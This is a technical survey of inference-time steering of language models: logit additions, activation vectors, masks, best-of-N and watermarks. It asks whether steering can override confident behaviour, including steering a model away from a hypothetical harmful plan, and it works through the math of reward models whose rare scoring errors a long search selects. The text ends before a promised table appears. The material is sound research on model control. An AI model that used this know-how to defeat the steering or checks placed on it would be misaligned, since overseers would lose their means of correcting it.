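# Can steering that adds to a model's logits override behaviour the model is confident about?

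## Logits, confidence and three kinds of steering

Steering a language model means changing what it writes while it is running, without retraining it. Developers use it, for instance, to make a model refuse dangerous requests or reason in steps before it answers. Steering is appealing partly because retraining is expensive and may need repeating for every new application, user population or safety requirement (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*). Many steering methods add something to the scores from which the model picks its next word, or to the internal activity that produces those scores.

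Researchers disagree about whether adding to a model's logits can reverse behaviour that the model is almost certain to produce, or mainly changes behaviour that was already uncertain. Some of the disagreement comes from the word "certain", which has two meanings here.

### From logits to probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

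p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The next token is then a random draw from these probabilities or, in "greedy" decoding, simply the most probable one.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words and the text so far is "The film was". The table gives invented logits for the four words and the result of adding 2 to the logits of the two negative words.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logit after the addition | New probability |
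|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 5 | 93.0% | 5 | 81.0% |
| fine | 2 | 4.6% | 2 | 4.0% |
| dull | 1 | 1.7% | 3 | 11.0% |
| awful | 0 | 0.6% | 2 | 4.0% |

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all four would multiply every term by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The logit gap is the difference between the logits of the favoured token and an alternative, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. "Good" starts 4 above "dull", so it is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable. Steering cuts the gap to 2 and the ratio to about 7. "Fine" loses a little probability although its logit is unchanged, because the total in the denominator has grown.

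Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the tokens:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) ln p(i)

Low entropy means the model is confident about its next token. Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and for four tokens it peaks at ln 4, about 1.39 nats, when all are equally likely. The entropy of the distribution in the table rises from 0.31 to 0.67 nats after the addition.

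The cut-off for "low" entropy is a matter of choice. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) computes H at every step and sets the cut-off at a quantile, so that, for example, the top tenth of tokens always count as high-entropy. A fixed cut-off would pick out fewer tokens as training made the model more confident. Some methods use the probability of the most likely token instead of entropy. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) treat a model as uncertain when that probability falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model family.

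### Two levels of confidence

Both measures describe token-level confidence, which concerns only the next token. Outcome-level confidence is how often resampling the model's text from a given point leads to the same final behaviour. A model can have high confidence at one level and low confidence at the other.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a model answering a question about the current British head of state. Partway through its reasoning it writes "The current year is", and the next token may be 2021 or 2024. The answer is Queen Elizabeth if the token is 2021 and King Charles if it is 2024, and the closing tokens are nearly deterministic given the text before them. Someone who checked only those tokens would conclude that the model was certain, but resampling from before the year would show that either answer was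 possible.

Small chances of picking another token also add up over a long text. If the favoured token has a probability of 99.5% at each of 300 steps, the model produces the whole favoured text only about 22% of the time (0.995 to the power 300). Most departures will be harmless changes of wording, but any of them could change what the rest of the text says.

Conversely, a model's wording can vary while its answer stays the same. A model that answers "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris" at random has high entropy over its words and none over its meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, grouped answers that entail one another, and computed entropy over the groups. When asked which sector of construction refineries and mills belong to, Llama 2 Chat 70B phrased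 its answer differently each time but always meant the industrial sector. Entropy over wording wrongly marked this as a likely fabrication, while entropy over meanings did not. Across 30 combinations of model and task, entropy over meanings predicted wrong answers with an average score of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wording, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of a model's uncertainty about words therefore has no bearing on what it asserts.

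Outcome-level confidence is much more expensive to measure than entropy. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, start from one greedily decoded text. At each position t they take every next token with a probability of at least 5%, let the model continue from each of these many times, and record the final answers. The share of answer a at position t is then

o_t(a) = Σ_w p(w | text so far) × (share of continuations after w that end in a)

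This took 1.77 billion tokens for 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, with 200 continuations per branch. The resulting curves stay flat or drift slowly over long stretches and change sharply at a few places. A single token where the curve changes sharply is called a forking token. Once nearly all the weight in o_t is on one answer and stays there, the model has reached commitment, and resampling the rest of the text almost always gives the same outcome.

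These figures have sampling error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of continuations. A share of 50% estimated from 200 continuations of one branch has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. With 20 continuations, the standard error is 11 points, which is enough to make a flat stretch look like a turning point.

### Decoding-time guidance

The most direct kind of steering works on the next-token distribution itself. At each step a scoring rule rates the candidate tokens, and the program adds w times the score to each token's log-probability, where w is the steering strength. After renormalising, the model samples from

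p(token) × exp(w × score)

Adding to a token's logit gives the same result as adding to its log-probability, because the two differ by a constant that is the same for every token. The table above is an example of guidance with w = 2 and a score of 1 for each negative word.

Methods differ mainly in where the score comes from. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) uses a fixed bonus for tokens that are statistically typical of the desired style, but only if they are already among the base model's top candidates. Chittepu and colleagues describe methods that take the score from a reward model, a separate network that rates text for qualities such as helpfulness.

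The score added to the logits can also come from a second language model. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies the main model's probability for each token by a smaller model's probability raised to the power λ, which is the same as adding λ times the smaller model's log-probability to the main model's logit. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, need only one model. They run it with and without a written principle in the prompt, use the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities as the score, and add this to the logits from the run with the principle. If the principle makes a token three times as likely, a strength of 1 multiplies its probability by three again, before renormalising.

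### Reward-weighted sampling

Reward-weighted sampling applies the same tilt to whole outputs. If y is a complete response to prompt x, and r(x, y) is its reward, the target is

p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

again after renormalising. Here 1/β plays the part of w. The formula is the exact solution to a trade-off: it maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the steered distribution has moved from the original one. In practice one draws a number of complete responses and reweights them, or uses the cruder best-of-N method, which keeps only the response with the highest reward.

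Applying a reward token by token does not, in general, give the same distribution. To reproduce the whole-output tilt exactly, the amount added to each token's logit would have to be

ln E[ exp(r / β) ]

with the average taken over everything the model might go on to write after that token. Chittepu and colleagues note that this average is intractable, and that token-level methods do not match it.

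Suppose a good ending earns a reward of 1 and any other ending earns 0, with 1/β = 2. A token that leads to the good ending 90% of the time should gain 1.91, and one that leads there 10% of the time should gain 0.49, so the gap between them shifts by 1.42. If both led there equally often, they would gain the same amount and their relative probabilities would stay the same. Because the exact tilt averages over endings, it changes the choice between tokens only as far as that choice affects the outcome. Decoding-time guidance with a score that takes little compute can also change wording that has no effect on the outcome.

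### Activation steering

Activation steering intervenes earlier, inside the network. A transformer, the architecture of all the models in these experiments, keeps a vector of numbers called the hidden state for each position in the text and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions and a feed-forward network processes the result. After the last layer, as *Angular Steering* (2025) sets out, an "unembedding" step converts the hidden state into logits, and the softmax does the rest. Steering adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state h at some layer, with strength α:

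h → h + αv

The vector v is usually a difference of means. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) had a model generate 500 texts that show a trait, such as joy or malice, and 500 that do not, then subtracted the average hidden state of the second set from that of the first. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding the vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, its constant term, so steering closely resembles light retraining.

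Suppose the addition comes after the last layer, and leave normalisation aside. If W is the unembedding matrix, the logits become

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

Each token's logit changes by α times the dot product of v and that token's row of W. This change is the same whatever the preceding text, so the method is a form of decoding-time guidance, with the unusual feature that its token scores come from v and W.

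In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single vector at the last layer of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The token it matched best was "To". The vector was added at every position, but probabilities rose most at the first generated token, because the effect of a constant addition depends on the logits it is added to. Appending "To" to each prompt without using the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

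Real transformers differ from this simple picture in two ways. The first is normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size just before the unembedding. Doubling α therefore does not double the vector's effect on the logits, and the gaps between the model's original logits shrink as αv grows. If αv is as long as h and at right angles to it, their sum is 1.41 times as long as h, so rescaling cuts an original logit gap of 3 to about 2.1, before counting v's own effect on the logits.

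The other departure comes from later layers, which process whatever an earlier layer hands them. A vector added midway changes what attention looks for and what it retrieves as well as the output of the feed-forward networks, all at once, and *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes that no single added term captures the result. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as

LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

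where LN is the normalisation, h here stands for the unsteered hidden state at the end of the network, and R(α) collects every indirect effect.

Measurements by Sinii and colleagues suggest how far this is from a plain addition. They tracked the change that each vector caused as it moved through the layers. One layer on, the change pointed in nearly the same direction for every token (cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means identical directions). The agreement weakened in later layers, then rose again towards the output. By the end, vectors from different layers below the last had similar average effects, with similarities of 0.75 or more, but the last-layer vector's effect resembled theirs only weakly, at about 0.21. Steering at an earlier layer therefore seems to change the logits in a broadly consistent direction, but the later layers shape that change, and it varies from one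 token to the next.

### The question and three views of it

A model can be confident about its next token or about the final outcome, so the question has two versions. The first is whether adding to the logits can make the model choose a token it would otherwise give a very low probability. The second is whether adding to the logits can change the outcome when nearly every resampled continuation reaches the same one.

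Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, give evidence that steering works only while the model is undecided, before it commits. Fei and colleagues, and more recently *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), argue that the decisions that matter are mostly uncertain ones, so steering seldom has to override a confident choice. A third view, that strong enough steering overrides settled behaviour, draws on Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025). In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, they found that, within limits, activation steering shifts the log-odds of a behaviour, ln(p/(1−p)), in proportion to the strength of the steering.

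## How much must be added to change a confident choice

### The odds formula

Take one option with probability p, and let every other possible token share the remaining 1 − p. Adding d to the option's logit multiplies its term in the softmax by eᵈ and leaves the other terms as they were. After renormalising, the option's new probability is

p′ = p·eᵈ / (1 − p + p·eᵈ)

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ gives a simpler rule for the odds:

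p′ / (1 − p′) = eᵈ × p / (1 − p)

The addition multiplies the odds by eᵈ whatever p was, so the log-odds shift by exactly d. The probability, however, changes with d at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.0099 for an option at 1%, and almost 0 for an option very close to 0 or 1. A small addition therefore changes the probability about 25 times as much when the choice is even as when the model is 99% sure.

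| Probability of the alternative | After adding 2 | Addition that gives 50% | KL divergence at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 2.2 | 0.5 nats |
| 1% | 7% | 4.6 | 1.6 nats |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.9 | 2.8 nats |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 13.8 | 6.2 nats |

Adding ln((1 − p)/p) to the logit of an option with probability p brings that probability to 50%. This amount is the option's starting log-odds with the sign reversed, and it grows by about 2.3 with each tenfold fall in p. A large enough addition can therefore override any finite degree of confidence, but one that nearly evens out a 90–10 choice leaves a one-in-a-thousand option below 1%.

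These probabilities matter when the program samples. Under greedy decoding, the selected token stays the same until d exceeds the logit gap, then switches to the alternative. If the remaining probability is spread over many tokens, the alternative can become the most probable token with a probability well below 50%.

Whether 6.9 is a lot to add depends on the size of the score. Zhu and colleagues compute the score by comparing the model's probabilities with and without a written principle in the prompt. Suppose the principle raises the probability of a refusal's first word from 0.01% to 0.1%. The score for that word is then ln 10, or about 2.3. A steering strength of 1 raises the probability from 0.1% to about 1%, and a strength of 3 raises it to about 50%. Zhu and colleagues assume that the model can already give the desired response, and write that otherwise it needs training.

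The KL divergence in the last column of the table is

½ ln(½ / p) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − p))

Adding to a single logit leaves the relative odds of all the other tokens unchanged, so it gives that token a chosen probability with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original distribution. A fixed addition of 2 produces a divergence of 0.41 nats when the token starts at 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.008 at 0.1%. The divergence is small when the model is confident in another token because the addition moves little probability, which also makes it weak at those steps.

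The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and the rule extends to graded scores for whole responses. Chittepu and colleagues subtract a safety cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward that tilts the model's responses. They show that as λ rises, the expected safety cost falls at a rate equal to the cost's variance under the current tilted distribution, divided by β. If nearly all of a model's responses to a prompt are equally harmful, the variance is close to zero and raising λ barely lowers the expected cost at first.

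### Masks

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines a mask as adding 0 to the logit of each allowed token and minus infinity to all the others. Every logit that a network computes is finite, so a disallowed token's logit becomes minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the token's probability is zero, however confident the model was in it. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) applies an adjustable penalty γ to disallowed tokens, which becomes a mask when γ is infinite.

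The difference between a large penalty and an infinite one shows only at extreme confidence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, tried both on reasoning models that go on re-examining an answer they have already reached. At the end of each reasoning step, their program asks for a trial answer on a separate branch. Once several answers in a row agree, it suppresses the words "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which tend to open another round of checking. The hard version uses a mask. The soft version adds

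−10 × (1 − ρᶜ)

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and c counts how many of these words the model has written since the answers agreed. The first such word goes unpenalised, and the penalty then approaches −10, which multiplies a word's odds by about 0.000045. That would cut "Wait" from 99% to 0.4%, but only from 99.99% to 31%. If the alternatives to "Wait" had a combined chance of one in a million, "Wait" would still come out at 98%.

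In practice, the bounded penalty achieved most of the mask's reduction in length. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen wrote 25% fewer tokens with the mask and 21% fewer with the penalty. Part of this difference must come from the words that the penalty lets through before it builds up. Accuracy was 65.7% with the mask and 66.5% with the penalty, compared with 64.6% with neither. Both methods changed the model's wording considerably but had little effect on its final answers.

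A mask's KL divergence is finite even though it adds an infinite amount to the logits. If the model gave the allowed tokens a total probability of α, one masked step has a divergence of ln(1/α), as Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. This is 4.6 nats when the allowed tokens had 1% and 6.9 when they had 0.1%. Both figures are higher than those in the table because a mask raises the alternative to 100%. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the same formula and shows that no other distribution over the allowed tokens is closer to the original. The divergences of successive steps add up, so ten masked tokens in a row, each from a set to which the model gave 10%, have a total divergence of 23 nats.

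Reddy and colleagues studied masks that force a model to write in JSON, a data format whose objects open with a brace, when it would have started with an ordinary word such as "Ok". In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. The masked model produced valid JSON but filled in 27, the value of 2x − 1, with probability 0.46. When the model first wrote a free draft and then wrote the JSON with the draft in view, it put nearly all its probability on the correct answer, 14. Across six models and four datasets, the share of outputs that were both valid and correct rose from 32.9% to 43.5% on average.

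In that example the mask controlled every token it applied to, but it forced the model into text the model would hardly ever have written, and the model then produced its answer from that text. The draft instead raises the probability p of the required tokens, so the mask has less to override.

Masking invalid tokens at each step also gives different results from sampling without a mask and keeping only the valid texts. Suppose a text can open with A, at 60%, or B, at 40%, and that without a mask the model would go on to satisfy the constraint 1% of the time after A and every time after B. Both openings are allowed, so the mask leaves B at 40%, even though 98.5% of the valid texts the unmasked model would write open with B. *Attention Meets Reachability* makes the general point that an exact method would have to weight each token by the chance of eventually completing a valid text, which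 a mask does not do.

Masks also require someone to list the tokens in advance. This is easy for a data format but hard for a behaviour such as deceiving a user, which a model can do in many different words.

### Methods that cannot override a confident choice

Some steering methods rule out an override by design. Contrastive decoding, introduced in *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), scores each token by its log-probability under a large "expert" model minus its log-probability under a small "amateur" one. This is meant to remove faults, such as repetition, that are worse in small models. Subtracting the amateur's log-probability adds an amount with no upper limit to the expert's logits.

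Li and colleagues show that, without a safeguard, a finite addition can override a model's near-certainty and produce a useless result. In a sentence where "1961" was a correct continuation, the expert model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the amateur model gave it 8 in a hundred trillion. Subtracting the amateur's log-probability from the expert's added about 30, which gave the token a score of 10.6, far above those of "1961" and "Hawaii".

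A filter prevents this. It keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the expert, and sets the scores of the rest to minus infinity. This removes every token whose expert logit is more than ln 10, or about 2.3, below the top token's. Once the top token has more than 10/11 of the probability, about 91%, no other token can pass, and the contrast has no effect however large it is.

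The filter leaves confident tokens alone by design. The tokeniser splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. The contrast for "orn" is therefore only 0.0006, lower than for many bad continuations, so without the filter the method would misspell the word. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* has a similar limit, because it adds its fixed bonuses only to tokens already among the model's top candidates. When a method of this kind leaves confident tokens unchanged, the result is not evidence that an unfiltered push of the same size would have failed.

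Ordinary sampling settings can have the same effect by accident. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level, often 95%. Suppose the favourite has 99% and the alternative 1%. If the program applies this cut before steering, no finite addition can bring the alternative back. If it steers first, adding 2 to the alternative's logit raises it to 7% and lowers the favourite to 93%, so the alternative survives the cut. With the same addition, an alternative that starts at 0.1% reaches only 0.7%, so the cut removes it in either order.

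Multiplying all the logits by a positive factor does not change the top token either. *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2025) does this in masked diffusion models, which fill in a row of blanks over several rounds, starting with the most confident positions. At each round, a reward model rates the current guess at the whole text, and the method multiplies all the logits by a factor that grows with the rating. This scales every logit gap at a position equally, so each position keeps its top token and the factor can only change which positions the model fills in first.

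That is enough to change the finished text, because each filled position affects the guesses for those still blank. Asked "Where is my mouse pad?", the standard method settled early on "The mouse" and ended with the mouse being eaten by cats. With the reordering, the model wrote that the mouse pad was on the laptop. Across six reward models, the method won 56% to 61% of comparisons with the standard one and lost 35% to 40%. Gwak and colleagues also prove that reward weighting never lowers the expected reward, but their proof covers multiplying probabilities by the exponential of a reward. That adds to the logits, whereas their program multiplies them.

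### Many small pushes

Each calculation so far covers a single token. A model usually has many points at which it could leave a course of action, and steering can push it to do so at each one.

Suppose a harmful plan takes 50 steps, and the model has a 0.2% chance of abandoning it for good at each step. It completes the plan about 90% of the time (0.998 to the power 50). Adding 2 to the logit of the exit at every step raises the chance of leaving at each step to about 1.46%, and the model then completes the plan about 48% of the time. Raising the chance of leaving to 50% at a single step would take an addition of 6.2. Spreading the addition over all the steps also changes the model's behaviour less, with a total KL divergence from the unsteered model of about 0.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the single-step change.

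A model with a 0.2% chance of leaving its plan at each of 50 steps leaves it 9.5% of the time without steering, so it is not very confident about the outcome. Adding 2 to the logit for leaving at every step raises that to 52%. The gain from repetition is smaller than it looks, because adding 2 once to a single choice with a 9.5% alternative would raise that alternative to 44%.

Suppose instead that the model leaves the plan only 0.1% of the time over all 50 steps. Adding 2 at every step raises this to 0.7%, the same as for a single choice at 0.1%, and reaching an even chance would take 6.5 at every step. When leaving is rare, adding d at every step multiplies the odds of leaving by roughly eᵈ in total, however many steps there are. Steering at every step can therefore overcome high confidence about individual tokens, but high confidence about the outcome is about as hard to overcome as the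 same confidence about a single choice.

The calculation assumes that the model never returns to the plan after leaving it. If it returned after half of its exits, the steered model would complete the plan about 69% of the time instead of 48%. The calculation also assumes that the score favours the exit at every step, which requires a scoring rule that detects an exit however it is worded. Watermarking adds a fixed amount to the logits of selected tokens throughout a text, so measurements of it show how such additions affect confident and uncertain steps.

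### Sampling until the alternative appears

Best-of-N sampling selects among finished responses without changing the model's probabilities, so it can select the desired response only if the model generates it. If that response has probability e, it takes 1/e draws on average to get it once, and the chance of getting it at least once in N draws is 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

| Probability of the desired response | Draws for a 50% chance of one | Draws for a 95% chance |
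|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

Here e is a share of complete responses, so the relevant confidence is the model's confidence in the overall outcome. In the first 50-step example, the model was 99.8% confident at every step, yet there is an even chance that at least one of seven sampled responses abandons the plan.

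Best-of-N multiplies the odds of a rare response by about N, provided the reward model scores that response highest, so it has roughly the same effect as adding ln N to a logit. Seven draws are equivalent to adding about 2, and a thousand to adding 6.9. To double the addition, best-of-N has to square the number of draws, whereas decoding-time guidance only has to change one number.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N overstates the divergence in such cases. Researchers long treated ln N − (N − 1)/N as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As the number of draws increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For a desired response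 with a probability of 0.1% and 693 draws, the formula gives 5.5 nats. If the reward only separates desired from undesired responses, the true figure is 2.8 nats, as in the first table, because the result is the same even split between desired and undesired responses.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put the requirement for samples in general terms. Their measure of coverage compares a target distribution π\*, which produces the responses one wants, with the base model's distribution π:

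C = average of π\*(y) / π(y), over responses y drawn from π\*

If the target consists of the base model's own desired responses in their original proportions, π\* is 1/e times π for each of them, so C is 1/e. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can compete with the target once N exceeds C by a factor that depends on the range and accuracy of the reward model. Up to constants and a logarithm, the shortfall in true reward is then at most

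R × C / N + √N × ε

where R is the largest possible reward and ε is the typical error of the reward model, the root of its mean squared error over the base model's responses. More draws shrink the first term and increase the second.

The second term matters most when the desired response is rare, because a search long enough to find it is also long enough to find equally rare scoring errors. For example, a reward model on a scale from 0 to 1 that is exactly right except for one response in a thousand, which deserves 0 but scores 1, has a mean squared error of only 0.001. But 1,000 draws will contain one such response on average, and √N × ε is then 1, the entire range of the reward.

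Huang and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments. They sampled 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small model, to each problem in a set of elementary mathematics questions. Choosing among the responses with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the base model, while using a better 7-billion-parameter reward model raised it by 13.1%. They also prove that, with an imperfect reward model, poor coverage limits every alignment method in their framework, whatever its computing budget. Adding directly to the logits avoids waiting for a rare response to appear, but if the added scores come from the same reward model, the method still depends on that model to distinguish a rare good response from a rare bad one.

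Sampling exactly from the exponential tilt takes no less computation. Rejection sampling draws responses and accepts each with a probability that depends on its reward. Huang and colleagues show that simulating the tilt with this method takes on the order of exp(R/β) draws. With R = 1 and 1/β = 6.9, the strength that raises a response's probability from one in a thousand to one half, it takes about 1,000 draws.

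Selecting partway through a response reduces the number of draws needed. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing the best of several continuations after each block of text generally achieves similar results with about a tenth as many candidates. This works when a partial text already indicates whether the finished response is likely to be good. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) analyses a related method, sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of partial texts, copies those a reward model rates highly, drops the others, and extends the remaining texts by another step.

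They prove that without guidance along the way, the computation needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps T. It becomes polynomial if the reward model's ratings are consistent from one step to the next, with an error per step of no more than about 1/T. Roughly, this is because errors compound. Over 50 steps, an error of 2% per step multiplies up to a factor of 2.7, and an error of 10% to a factor of 117. They also prove that steering a single text in this way, with no correction, cannot match the target distribution to arbitrary accuracy unless the reward model is perfect.

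Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, use sampling to find a better addition. They add random vectors to the hidden state just before the unembedding, which shifts the logits, and let the model write a complete response under each set of vectors. They average the vectors, weighting each by the exponential of its response's reward, and use the average as the centre for the next round. Responses that were rare at the start become more common each round, so the wait of 1/e draws no longer fully applies. Rewards rose faster than with best-of-N for the same number of samples. The early rounds still depend on some random vectors leading to better responses than others, because if every response earns the same reward, the weights are equal and the average contains no information about which way to push.

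## The view that steering works only while the model is undecided

On this view, an addition to the logits or activations can change the result while the model is undecided, but has almost no effect once the model has settled on an answer. The most direct evidence comes from Zur and colleagues, who steered a model from successive points in its reasoning and compared the results with how settled its answer was at each point. More evidence comes from watermarking, which makes fixed additions to the logits so that a detector can later recognise the text as machine-written.

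### Finding where an answer becomes settled

Zur and colleagues used Forking Paths Analysis, which Bigelow and colleagues introduced in their first work on forking tokens. Like *Forking Fast*, it takes one complete response, the base text, resamples the rest of it from every position, and records how often each final answer results. These frequencies are the outcome distribution at that position. Bigelow and colleagues drew 30 continuations for each plausible token and used a second language model to extract the final answers.

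The last step is to detect sudden changes in the outcome distribution. The program measures how far the distribution at each position is from the one at the start, which gives a single curve for the whole text. A statistical model divides the curve into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates the probability of a break at every position.

Bigelow and colleagues ran this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with 30 questions from each of seven tasks. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. Up to token 34, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia Sara", an actress with the same birthday in a different year, and almost all the probability in the outcome distribution shifted to her name.

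Many texts had no such break. The share of texts with at least one break ranged from zero for a coin-flip puzzle to 63% for a task that asks for the last letters of four names. In most texts without a break, the model stayed confident in one answer throughout.

### Steering before and after the fork

Zur and colleagues worked with Llama-3.2 3B Instruct. In their main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and ended with a 3% loss. The outcome distribution moves sharply from the correct answer to the wrong one at the word "loss", token 114.

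Their steering vector for the correct answer was the difference of means between 500 texts that ended in that answer and 500 that ended in another. They computed a vector at each position in the text, tested each one as a classifier on other texts, and kept the one that best separated the two groups. It came from position 200, near the end of the text, and classified about 80% of texts correctly.

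They then cut the base text at each position and had the model continue from there ten times, adding the vector at every new token. They measured steering success as the share of these continuations that reached the correct answer, minus the share expected without steering. Success was fairly high until token 114, then dropped to nearly zero. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between success at a position and the unsteered probability of the correct answer was 0.57 for this question and averaged 0.64 over the four questions they tested. In the other three questions, success also shifted at the same places as the outcome distribution.

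The vector worked best early in the text, even though it came from a part of the text where the model had probably already stated its answer.

However, the experiment covered only one model, four questions and one steering strength. Zur and colleagues chose questions on which the most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten samples, so they did not test a case in which the model was confident from the start, which is where overriding it would matter most. They also sampled only ten continuations per position, and even ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Still, success was low at dozens of successive positions, so the drop itself is hard to doubt.

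*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) has similar examples from the same model. The intervention weakens a direction in the activations that favours common tokens. In one mathematics problem, the unsteered model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and left the birthday host out of its count. With the direction weakened, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and reached the right answer. In this and two other problems, the new token had ranked second or third without steering, so the intervention only had to move a highly ranked token to the top. These three cases are illustrative and do not give a success rate.

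*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the timing of steering matters. The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that tended to answer mathematics questions immediately, with first tokens such as "$" or "16". Steering internal features associated with reasoning made the model reason before answering. The experimenters steered at only one step and varied which step it was. With the single top feature, the effect fell sharply after the first step and soon approached the unsteered level, while with ten features it declined gradually. However, some unsteered responses end after about three tokens, so later steering may fail because little text remains.

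Newer and larger models also settle on answers abruptly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three models' reasoning after each sentence and asked for a final answer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. If steering works only before this boundary, it has to come early in the reasoning.

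Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the boundary, the model kept its original answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the model kept its answer 27% and 72% of the time, respectively. But the later changes may have had less effect because the reasoning before the boundary was still intact and was already enough to produce the answer. The experiment also altered the text rather than the logits or activations.

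### Watermarks as a test of a fixed addition

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a scheme that much later work builds on. Before each new token, the program uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary, often half. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual.

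Anyone who knows the seeding rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. Ordinary text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. The detector computes

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

and reports a watermark if z exceeds a threshold. Human text passes a threshold of 4 about three times in 100,000.

The split is random, so the model's preferred token is sometimes green and sometimes not. The number of extra green tokens therefore measures how often a fixed addition to the logits changes the model's choices.

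Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a lower bound on this number using a quantity they call spike entropy:

S = Σₖ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ), with m = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1))

A token with a tiny probability contributes almost all of it to the sum, while a token with probability 1 contributes only 1/(1 + m). Spike entropy is therefore lowest when the model is certain, and it approaches 1 when the probability spreads over very many tokens. The expected number of green tokens is at least

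T × S × γe^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1))

where S is the average over the text.

The bound follows from looking at one token at a time. If a token with probability p is green, its term in the softmax grows to pe^δ. Since a share γ of the other tokens are also green, their combined term grows on average to (1 − p)(1 + γ(e^δ − 1)). The token's new probability is its term divided by the sum of the two. Using the average sum can only underestimate the token's average new probability, because 1/x is convex. Multiplying by γ, the chance that the token is green, and adding over all tokens gives the bound.

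With γ = ½ and δ = 2, the bound on the share of green tokens rises from 50% when the model is certain to 88% when its probability is widely spread. The table compares the bound with exact values for four invented distributions. In those with a favourite token, the remaining probability is spread thinly over many others.

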